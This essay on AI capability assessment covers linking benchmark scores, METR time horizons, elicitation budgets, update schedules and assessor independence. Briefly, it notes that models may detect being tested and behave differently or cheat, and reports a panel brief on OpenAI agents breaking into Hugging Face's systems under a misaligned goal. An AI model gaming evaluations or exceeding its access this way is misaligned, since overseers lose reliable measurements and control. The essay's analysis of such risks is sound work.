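In the invented example below, the assessor sets the difficulty of test A at zero. Model 2 is the anchor because it is the only model that takes both tests.

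| Result | Calculation | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 scores 50% on test A | ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 | Model 1: *a* = 0 |
| Model 2 scores 88% on test A | ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.992 | Model 2: *a* = 1.99 |
| Model 2 scores 27% on test B | 1.992 − ln(0.27/0.73) = 2.987 | Test B: *b* = 2.99 |
| Model 3 scores 73% on test B | 2.987 + ln(0.73/0.27) = 3.982 | Model 3: *a* = 3.98 |

On the common scale, model 3 is as far ahead of model 2 as model 2 is of model 1. Plotting the raw scores on one line could make it look as if models had got worse, because the scores drop from 88% for model 2 to 73% for model 3. The formula also predicts that model 3 would score 98% on test A, so test A would soon be useless for telling new models apart.

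The calculation treats ability as a single number, so test B must measure the same skill as test A at a harder level. If test B contained a lot of cryptography and model 3's developer had concentrated on it, the method would overrate model 3 at the skills in test A. The formula also assumes that a unit of ability has the same effect on both tests, and that scores can run from 0% to 100%, which is not true of a multiple-choice test where guessing earns 25%. Most importantly, the assessor must run the same snapshot of model 2, the anchor, on both tests with the same tools and budget, and neither test can have leaked into model 2's training data.

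Every link between tests adds error. If each test has 100 independent tasks and each model attempts each task once, the standard error of *a* − *b* is 1/√(100*P*(1 − *P*)). For model 3 on test B this is about 0.23, which gives a 95% margin of ±0.44. To place model 3 relative to test A, the assessor must also include the errors in both of the anchor's scores. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the three squared errors, which widens the margin to ±0.87. The predicted score on test A still has a narrow range, 96% to 99%, but only because strong models all score near the top of an easy test. After five such links the margin would be about ±1.7, almost as wide as the gap between models 1 and 2.

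Random errors partly cancel out over a long chain, but a bias that recurs at each link accumulates. Suppose the assessor improved its harness between the two tests, and this raised the anchor's score on test B from 27% to 40%. If the assessor reused the anchor's old score on test A, it would mistake the better harness for an easier test. It would put test B at 2.40, and a model that scored 73% with the new harness at 3.39 instead of 3.98. Assessors usually improve their harnesses, so this mistake would make progress look slower at every link. They can avoid it by rerunning the anchor on the old test with the new harness, which is presumably much less work than writing the new test was.

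Anchors should score near the middle of both tests. With 100 tasks, the standard error of the ability estimate is 0.20 at a score of 50% and 0.71 at 98%, and a score of 100% gives no finite estimate. Several anchors are better than one, because their average is more precise and because wide disagreement between them suggests that the tests measure different skills. The assessor also has to run the anchors while they are still available. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that some older models were no longer publicly available when METR revised its tests in January 2026. Open-weight models make good anchors because the assessor can keep a copy.

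### Measuring the length of tasks

METR and AISI avoid a chain of anchors by measuring difficulty in human time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do its tasks and times them. It then estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. (The model itself usually works much faster than the human did.) The formula is

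*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the linking formula again, with ln *h* as the ability, ln *t* as the difficulty and a slope added. But because human timings fix the difficulty of each task, a new model need not share any test with an old one.

The horizon for 80% success is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), which can be far shorter than *h*, the horizon for 50% success. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%, so a report has to state the success rate used.

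The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. In January, METR had human timings for only five of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more.

Changing the tasks also changes the results, even though human time is supposed to be a fixed yardstick. In its January revision, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 of its 33 models. The models themselves had not changed. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

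| Model | Horizon on old tasks | Horizon on new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, snapshot 0314 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, snapshot 1106 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

All but one of the new estimates fall within the old intervals. But the estimates for the oldest models fell and those for the newer ones rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth from 4.6-fold a year to 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The two GPT-4 snapshots show how much this can matter. The later snapshot's estimate was more than 50% higher than the earlier one's on the old tasks, but the two are almost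 level on the new tasks.

METR replaced its testing software at the same time, which could also have affected the results. To separate this effect from that of the change in tasks, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old software and the new. Two of the five did significantly better with the old software, but METR found that the switch explained only a small part of the overall change.

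#### How precise the horizons are

Estimates for the strongest models are much less certain, because few tasks are long enough to test them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish work that takes a person about a week. It gives the doubling time as about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

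Results also depend on the choice of statistical method. In March METR corrected a mistake that had distorted its curves, and the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower them by up to another 35%. Correcting for noise in the human times might lower them by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

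ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The growth rate therefore seems more reliable than the horizons, but only while the tasks stay the same, since METR's change of tasks shortened the doubling time by about 20%.

Equal doublings of a model's time horizon may not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. A model's time horizon can therefore rise from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth in the years when models were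 crossing that range probably took less improvement than it seemed to.

A horizon also applies only to the kind of task that produced it. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used METR's method on hacking tasks with ten security professionals. It found a horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That is a quarter of METR's figure for the same model on mostly software tasks, though a different computing budget may explain part of the gap.

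### Combining many tests in one index

Epoch AI, a research group, applies the anchor method to dozens of benchmarks at once in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which puts them on a single scale so that readers can compare models from different years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They gave each benchmark its own slope, so a unit of ability can raise the score more on one test than on another. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible combinations, but every model had taken at least four benchmarks, so every model serves as an anchor and the results do not depend on a single chain of comparisons.

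Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of an old benchmark, WinoGrande, at zero. On that scale, the first version of GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The frontier rose by 0.55 a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). The scores matched METR's time horizons fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks.

The index has weaknesses that follow from the assumptions behind linking. Many of the scores come from other organisations, which did not all use the same harness. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet. They also found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse, so a single number does not fully describe either family of models.

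This specialisation affects which model comes first. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) uses the rescaled version of the index that Epoch AI publishes. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Readers need good error margins to interpret such small gaps. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI has since changed its statistical model partly to provide them.

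A high index score doesn't guarantee good work outside the benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of the index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examined attempts to convert index scores into time horizons. At 80% success, the converted figures were 33 times the horizon OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected, because METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs. But Naam's comparison is still a strong argument against converting a score from one scale to another and then applying it to a workplace that neither scale measured.

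A general index would also be a poor warning of a specific danger, because a model could become much better at hacking while its average across 38 benchmarks barely changed. A government could instead fit the same formula to its own private hacking tests. It would have far less data than Epoch AI, but it could use the same harness throughout.

### How far elicitation moves a score

All three methods assume that testers try about equally hard with every model. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), government testers had already learned from joint exercises before July 2025 that small changes in method could greatly affect results. The table gives some of AISI's own measurements. The harness figure comes from its 2025 Trends Report and the others from its *More compute, more capability* (2026).

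| What changed | What AISI measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Best outside harness instead of a basic one, late 2024 | Success on software tasks | Up almost 40% |
| 1 million tokens raised to 10 million | Success on software tasks | Up about 25% |
| 1 million tokens raised to 5 million | Success on maths and academic questions | Up about 22% |
| 2.5 million tokens raised to 50 million | Length of hacking task the best models complete 80% of the time | From about 2 hours to 14 |
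| Larger budgets | Scores on a set of medical questions | Little or none |

In hacking, the larger budget increased the measured horizon sevenfold. Even if horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, newer models would take about 13 months to produce the same increase.

AISI's trend for the past year was also about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of extra computing. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

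AISI found that when a task takes a person ten times as long, a model needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens to do it. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a failure may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks to see how often low scores come from the test setup instead of the model.

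AISI knows that its 2.5 million token limit understates what models can do, but keeps it so that results stay comparable over time, as *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. The limit also delays saturation, because without it the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. As with ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, the capped results are useful for comparing models but not for estimating what a well-funded attacker could do.

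METR (2026) sensibly proposes reporting a score alone when extra spending barely changes it, and using a measure that accounts for spending when the score is still rising. For hacking, this means publishing a curve of scores against budget. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest budget at which a model stops reaching harder tasks.

More computing power cannot fix every problem with a test. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so its score may not show what it would do in ordinary use. It may also cheat, for instance by looking up the answer instead of working it out, so passing does not always demonstrate the skill the test is meant to measure.

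### A version record

An assessor can link old and new results only if it recorded how it got them. METR's public results page is a good start. Its dated log of changes includes the correction in March and the warning about long horizons in May. Readers can switch between results from the old and new task sets, and the page lists some recent models that METR has not measured.

A government could also attach a record to every finding. The record should identify the model snapshot by the developer's exact identifier rather than the product name. It should have separate fields for access and safeguards, since a tester may get a model early but with its filters still on. It should also list any earlier finding that the new one replaces and a date by which someone must check whether the new finding still holds.

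The entry below is invented, including the models, the test and all the figures. It shows a first version and a revision four weeks later.

| Field | Version 1.0 (invented) | Version 1.1 (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Model Q completes 41% of network attack tasks, about the same as Model P | Model Q completes 58% of the same tasks |
| Model snapshot | Q-2027-01-12, confirmed by the developer | Unchanged |
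| Test dates | 18–22 January 2027 | 15–19 February 2027 |
| Access | Developer's programming interface, before release | Same interface, after release |
| Safeguards | Hacking filters off | Unchanged |
| Tools | Harness 4.2, with code execution and no internet | Unchanged |
| Budget | 5 million tokens per attempt | 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Attempts | Ten per task | Unchanged |
| Test version | Network Tasks 3.0, with 120 tasks | Unchanged |
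| Human baseline | Experts timed on 50 tasks, estimates for the other 70 | Unchanged |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 34% to 48%; score still rising at the token limit | 95% interval of 51% to 65%; score level after 30 million tokens |
| Findings replaced | "No model completes more than a third of these tasks" (entry 31) | The 41% as a best estimate, and the comparison with Model P |
| Review date | 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

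The assessor changed only the budget, so the larger budget probably explains most of the 17-point rise. The old score of 41% remains correct for five million tokens, and anyone comparing Model Q with models tested at that budget should still use it. But the assessor had to withdraw the claim that Models P and Q are about equally capable, because it has not yet run Model P with 50 million tokens, and Model P might gain more or less than Model Q did. A reader who saw only Model Q's new score would probably conclude that it was ahead of Model P.

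Such a record need not reveal anything dangerous. The assessor can publish a test's version number and keep the tasks secret. AISI leaves model names out of its Trends Report, but it could give each model the same code name in every edition. Readers would then know which results belonged to the same model and could use that model as an anchor without learning who made it.

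## How often should an assessment be updated?

The invented record for Model Q had a review date. A real assessor would choose one based on how old the evidence will be when people read it and how much can change in that time. The *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises research on AI for governments, began as an annual publication in January 2025, but by October its chair had concluded that once a year was too slow.

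### The age of the evidence

Let *L* be the production lag, the number of months from the last test to publication, and *T* the update interval, the number of months between editions. The newest evidence is *L* months old on publication day and *L* + *T* months old just before the next edition. If readers arrive evenly throughout the interval, the evidence is on average *L* + *T*/2 months old when they read it.

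If what the report measures, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every *d* months at the frontier, it has grown by a factor of 2^(age/*d*) since the tests. An annual report with a four-month lag has an average age of 4 + 12/2 = 10 months. At that age, with *d* = 8, the frontier is 2^(10/8), or about 2.4, times the reported figure. The table compares this schedule with a quarterly report that takes a month to produce.

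| Schedule | Age when read | Behind if *d* = 8 | Behind if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, four-month lag | Average: 10 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| Annual, four-month lag | Worst: 16 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| Quarterly, one-month lag | Average: 2.5 months | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| Quarterly, one-month lag | Worst: 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |

If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every eight months, someone who reads an annual report just before the next one comes out may learn that models can do one-hour tasks when they can already do four-hour ones. AISI's latest estimate of the doubling time is 4.7 months and METR's is about 3.6 months, so the last column of the table is closer to the current pace.

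The factor at the average age slightly understates the average factor, because the last months of the cycle do the most damage. Averaging the factor over the whole interval gives

(*d*/(*T* ln 2)) × (2^((*L* + *T*)/*d*) − 2^(*L*/*d*))

For the annual report this is 2.5 instead of 2.4 when *d* is 8, and 6.7 instead of 5.7 when *d* is 4.

Cutting the lag by a month lowers the average age by a month, while cutting the interval by a month lowers it by only half a month. An assessor with the annual report above could bring the average age down from ten months to seven either by publishing twice a year or by cutting the lag from four months to one, which wouldn't require an extra edition. The worst age falls by a month for each month cut from either number, so publishing twice a year would bring it down to ten months, while cutting the lag to one month would bring it down only to 13. Most people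 probably read a report soon after it comes out, which is another reason to work on the lag first.

More frequent editions also bring diminishing returns. Going from annual to quarterly takes three extra editions a year and reduces the average age by 4.5 months, or 1.5 months per extra edition. Going from quarterly to monthly takes eight more editions and reduces it by one more month, or about four days per extra edition. Unless an edition costs almost nothing, there is little reason to publish a full set of conclusions more than four times a year.

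Results in the same report can be out of date by different amounts. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the trend in the length of hacking tasks ends months before the newest results, and its last point is now about 17 months old. If task length has doubled every 4.7 months since then, a reader who relies on that point will underestimate the current length by a factor of about 12.

### Where steady doubling misleads

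A test score expressed as a percentage cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100%. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts created by the UN General Assembly, reported that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of 2,500 questions, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months. If the score kept doubling at that rate, it would reach 132% ten months later. Projections on the log-odds scale, which is used for linking tests, stay below 100%. On that scale the score rose by 2.24 units in 16 months, and ten more months at the same pace would take it to about 77%.

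Progress also comes in jumps, when new models arrive. The best standard score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8% in July and 62.7% in September. A report on that test would have stayed right for weeks and then become badly wrong in a day. A more useful measure for findings like this is the probability that the report still names the right leader. If new leaders arrive at random, once every *m* months on average, that probability is e^(−age/*m*), with age in months. With a new leader every two months, an annual report of average age has less than a 1% chance of naming the right one, and a quarterly report has a 29% chance. Even on publication day, the quarterly report has only a 61% chance, because its findings are already a month old. No written report is certain to identify the current leader, so anyone who needs to know which model is best this week would be better served by a list that testers keep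 up to date.

For findings that hardly move, such as why open-weight models are hard to protect, an annual check is plenty.

### Two years of the International AI Safety Report

The series began after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government commissioned it, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI provides part of its secretariat. The writers run no tests themselves but summarise other people's research, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Because time passes between a test and the paper about it, much of their evidence has already aged by the time they use it.

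The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, and its team issued a shorter "Key Update" in October. Bengio (2025) explained that AI was moving "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace", and that significant changes could happen within months, and sometimes within weeks.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the length of software and research tasks the best systems completed half the time rose from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. This at least threefold increase in seven months implies a doubling time of about 4.4 months or less. Reasoning models were new and their implications uncertain when the first edition of the annual report came out. By October, millions of people used them every day.

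Even the short update was out of date on one point when it appeared. According to PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the update reported that leading systems solved over 60% of a set of real software engineering problems, up from about 40% at the start of the year. The press release added that the figure had passed 70% since the writers finished, so roughly a third of the year's improvement so far had come while the update was in production. One sentence in a press release was enough to correct the figure, which suggests that it belonged in a table that someone could edit.

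A month later, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and how companies manage risk. Dividing the work by subject kept each update short, but it also meant that the account of what models could do was updated only once that year, and late. In a 12-month cycle, an update after nine months creates one stretch of nine months and another of three. Three-quarters of readers arrive in the long stretch, on average 4.5 months after the last edition, and the rest arrive in the short one, on average 1.5 months after the update. The overall average is 3.75 months plus the lag, compared with six months plus the lag without any update and three plus the lag with one at the midpoint. The late timing therefore added only 0.75 months to the average, but readers in early October still had nothing newer than January's edition.

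The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that its evidence dates from before December 2025. That lag of about two months is short for a document with over 100 contributing experts and several rounds of review. If the next edition appears a year after this one, this one's evidence will have been eight months old on average and 14 months old at worst. With a four-month doubling time, evidence of those ages puts readers behind by factors of 4 and 11 respectively.

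Some figures in the 2026 edition are out of date. It estimated that agents could reliably complete programming tasks about half an hour long. In November, METR's newest results showed models completing about a week of human work, though the two figures may rest on different success rates. The edition also reported that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week. By July, the UN panel put that number at over a billion.

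The 2026 edition is also narrower, which makes it easier to keep current. It covers only risks that arise at the frontier and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. Narrowing the scope was easier because the UN panel was about to cover the broader subjects.

The Key Updates seem to have stopped, at least for a while. Bengio said in November 2025 that the aim was "to continually provide decision-makers around the world with timely updates" before the second edition, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. *First key update* (2025), a page that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources revised on 1 June 2026, still mentioned only two. This is weak evidence, but it fits the team's description of the updates as a bridge to the next full edition. The team is most tired, and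 the report looks most current, in the months after a full edition. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in that period, nine weeks after the 2026 edition came out.

### The UN panel and the climate panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave its AI panel a more flexible schedule. The panel must produce one summary report a year, can add thematic briefs when it considers them necessary, and can update the Assembly up to twice a year. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before an intergovernmental meeting in Geneva. The newest data in the report were from 28 May, about five weeks before publication. The panel wrote that in a field moving this fast, "any snapshot requires a commitment to revision".

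The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* says the next annual report will inform a second meeting, in New York in May 2027. That leaves about ten months between the reports. With a five-week lag before publication, the evidence available to readers will be six months old on average and 11 months old at worst. If the capability being measured doubles every four months, it will be roughly 3 times the reported level after six months and 7 times after 11.

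The panel published its first brief on 21 September rather than waiting until May. The brief assessed how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. This was not one of the likely subjects the panel had listed in July, which included the environment, child safety and how well governance works. The panel issued an unedited advance version to have the brief ready for a week when world leaders were in New York.

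This brief shows that an assessment can become outdated in a way the doubling formula misses. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities" for loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In September, Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, said that the three conditions for loss of control had all occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) uses a weaker definition, which requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The February and September statements are compatible, since people did stop the agents. But an official who still relied on the February statement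 in October would have missed the most important evidence on the subject.

Climate assessments can be updated much less often. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes its full assessments roughly six or seven years apart, with special reports in between. The planet has been warming by about 0.2°C a decade, so a seven-year-old assessment understates the temperature by less than 0.15°C. A quantity that doubles every eight months would grow more than 1,400-fold in seven years. This calculation is not a forecast, but it shows why the climate panel's timetable would not work for AI.

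Governments approve the summaries of climate assessments line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown later. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, argues that scientific panels lose authority when they fail to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. The UN does not review or approve the AI panel's findings. This is one reason the panel could finish a brief in the same summer as the incident, but it may also make the brief easier for a government to ignore. Line-by-line approval would suit findings about AI that change slowly, such as how open-weight models spread, much better than a score.

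### Calendar, release or measured change

Fixed dates, like those for economic growth figures, are hard to manipulate and let readers know when to look. But a report with fixed dates misses whatever happens in between, and its authors have to publish even when they have nothing new to say. The dates can also depend on other people's schedules. Both the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel time their main reports for diplomatic meetings. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Bengio, found that the AI summits still rely on agendas set by each host and on an ad hoc secretariat. If a host postponed a summit, the report might well be delayed too. An assessor would do better to choose its own dates and let ministers bring the latest edition to whatever meeting they have.

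Updating with every new model makes sense for testing, and the EU's code does roughly this for companies' own reports. It works less well for general conclusions, because developers would decide when the government had to revise its judgement, and most releases would not change it. Some changes also happen without a release, such as when a better harness raises old models' scores or a developer revises a model under the same name.

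The assessor could instead update whenever its results change by more than a set amount. This is the most sensible rule in principle, because it ties publication to what readers care about. But the assessor has to keep testing, and the tests have to be good enough to detect a change. If models already score near the maximum on a test, further improvement can't raise their scores enough to trigger an update.

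Luck will also trigger some unnecessary updates. Suppose ten new models are no better than the current leader, but each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better by accident. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the assessor requires a second, independent set of attempts to confirm the result, the chance falls to about 2.5%. The second set won't catch an error that affects both, such as test answers that leaked into the training data.

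These rules work best together. An assessor can test models when they are released, publish conclusions on fixed dates, and publish early when a measured change is too urgent to wait.

### How many testers this takes

Testing on release means that developers set the workload. If they release *R* models a year that are worth testing, each test occupies a team for *w* weeks, and *k* teams each work 46 weeks a year, the share of the teams' time that testing takes up is

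*u* = *Rw*/(46*k*)

Suppose 24 models need testing each year and a full test takes one team four weeks. That is 96 team-weeks of work, slightly more than the 92 that two teams can supply. Three teams would be busy about 70% of the time (*u* = 70%), which looks comfortable.

But models don't arrive at even intervals. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), published on 21 July 2026, covered new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had come out five days earlier. If six models arrive in the same week, the three teams finish three of them after four weeks and the rest after eight. The table shows two ways to speed this up.

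| Arrangement | First results | Last results | Average wait for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three teams, four-week tests | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Six teams, four-week tests | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Three teams, two-week tests | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |

Halving the time a test takes works better than doubling the staff, and it costs less if testers can do it without lowering quality. They can write tasks and automate routine steps before a model arrives. In April and July, AISI published hacking results within about a week by using tests it already had. Testers should not cut elicitation without saying so, but they could publish the two-week result as a first estimate and revise it later.

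A testing team needs spare capacity because delays grow quickly as it gets busier. For a single team whose work arrives at random, the average wait before a test starts is *uw*/(2(1 − *u*)), where *u* is the share of time the team is busy and *w* is the length of each test. With four-week tests, the wait is under five weeks if the team is busy 70% of the time and 18 weeks if it is busy 90% of the time. Without that slack, results would come out months late, though a finance ministry might see a team that is idle for almost a third of the year as waste.

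The assessor could also screen models first. A one-week check of all 24 would take 24 team-weeks. If eight then needed the full four weeks, the total would be 56 team-weeks, which two teams could complete with time to spare. But a quick check may miss an ability that appears only after a lot of elicitation. Fully testing a few randomly chosen models that were screened out would show how often that happens.

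Governments can sometimes start testing a model before it is released. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request, so that officials could assess it before the public release on 9 July. Testers with early access can spread their work over a longer period, but others still have to rush on release day.

### The case against frequent updates

Officials have a lot to read, and few would want a full-length assessment four times a year. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. There is little direct evidence on how readers respond to frequent AI assessments, but if the first few updates contain nothing they need, they could start skipping them and miss an important one.

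Frequent updates can also present measurement noise as real change. METR's interval for GPT-5 is wide enough that the true time horizon could be about one doubling above or below the estimate. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by three-quarters of a doubling in three months, which is less than that margin. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise than this suggests, because an unusual task tends to affect both. Even so, officials should not conclude much from a rise from three hours to four, and headlines about small rises would encourage them to read too much into such changes.

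The third complaint is that laws take years to pass, so a legislature cannot use a new assessment every few months. Members also need to argue about the same document. If the evidence changes between the committee stage and the final vote, opponents of a bill can ask to wait for the next edition.

Frequent updates burden readers mostly when they are long. A short note listing what has changed takes a few minutes to read, so a reader who finds nothing relevant loses little time. To avoid reacting to noise in the results, an assessor can publish every result with its margin of error but change its stated conclusion only when the evidence clearly supports a change.

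Legislation can also be a reason to update often. A bill may take two years, but the decisive vote happens on one day, and the assessor rarely knows that day in advance. OTA's reports often missed votes for this reason. Because a vote could come at any time, members are sure to have recent evidence only if *L* + *T* is kept small. A committee can still work from a fixed text by citing a numbered edition, and the next edition can list which of those findings no longer hold. The bill itself should not depend on a particular score, which might be obsolete before the bill becomes law.

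Recent evidence also helps with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may commit governments to measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. A government that expects a new assessment in three months can adopt a provisional measure now and set a date to reconsider it. If assessments are annual, a mistaken measure stays in place longer.

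### A schedule with different speeds

An assessor can answer most of these objections by publishing different kinds of findings at different speeds. The times in the table are suggestions, and the assessor would have to adjust them to fit its staff and access.

| Publication | Contents | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Live results record | Every releasable result, with its version record | Within two weeks of each test |
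| Quarterly judgement | About four pages on what the best models can do and which earlier findings no longer hold | Four fixed dates a year, one-month lag |
| Full review | Safeguards, causes of risk, effects on society and quality of the tests | Every year or two |
| Alert | One confirmed result and what to do about it | Within days of a result crossing a preset threshold |

The live record would be for specialists and anyone who has to check a figure. It would also reveal disagreements that are hard to notice when figures appear in separate reports. In October 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath had been about 10% at the start of that year. The UN panel's report gives 19% for January 2025. The two figures may cover different sets of problems, or somebody may have later retested an old model with a better setup. A record that listed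 both figures, with the test version and the harness, would quickly show why they differ.

The quarterly judgement is what most officials would read. Writing it takes little work compared with the testing. If five people spent three weeks on each edition, the year's total would be 60 person-weeks, or about 1.3 full-time staff. When nothing important has changed, the edition can be a single paragraph with the date of the last search, as in a living medical review. Officials can then tell whether a finding has been rechecked or forgotten.

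The full review would refer to the live record for current scores instead of printing scores that will be out of date by the summer. This would leave more time for questions that need longer study, for outside review, and for research on society, which takes longer to produce than test results.

Alerts need the most careful design, because false alerts waste money and late ones are useless. The assessor should publish the thresholds for issuing an alert in advance, where that is safe. A threshold could be an open-weight model completing an attack that only closed models had managed before, or any model doing something on the assessor's list of things models cannot do. Fixing the thresholds in advance makes it harder for an assessor to exaggerate a result or for a minister to withhold one. A second team should confirm the result with fresh attempts, and the people who must act on an alert,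 such as hospitals' security staff, should know beforehand what they will need to do.

An alert threshold, like the American one for covered frontier models, becomes less useful as more models cross it, and readers would soon tire of an alert for each one. The assessor could retire a threshold once models from perhaps three developers have crossed it, and set a harder one in the next quarterly edition. If it has no harder test ready, it should say so in that edition, because alerts cannot warn of further progress until it has one.

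## Where should the assessor sit, and who should control it?

A fixed schedule helps only if nobody outside the assessor can stop its tests or hold back its results. In 2026 the White House told the American testing centre to stop publishing its reports and asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI.

Anyone can check how independent an assessor is by reading its founding law, its contracts and its agreements with companies for the answers to five questions:

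- Who appoints the head, and who can dismiss them?
- Who sets the budget, and for how long?
- Who chooses what to test?
- Who can delay or stop publication?
- Who can cut off access to models?

Ministers ultimately control most of these because AISI is part of a ministry. But developers control its access to models, and the White House interrupted that access though it had no authority over AISI. An assessor therefore needs some protection from its own ministers, from developers and from foreign governments. Protection from one may be useless against another. Even if a law had stopped ministers from dismissing AISI's director, Anthropic could still have withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute.

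### Offices that publish bad news

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) often publishes figures that the majority in Congress would prefer not to see. Republicans controlled both chambers in March 2017, when the CBO estimated that a Republican health bill would leave 24 million more people uninsured by 2026. They also controlled both in July 2025, when it estimated that President Trump's tax and spending law would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years.

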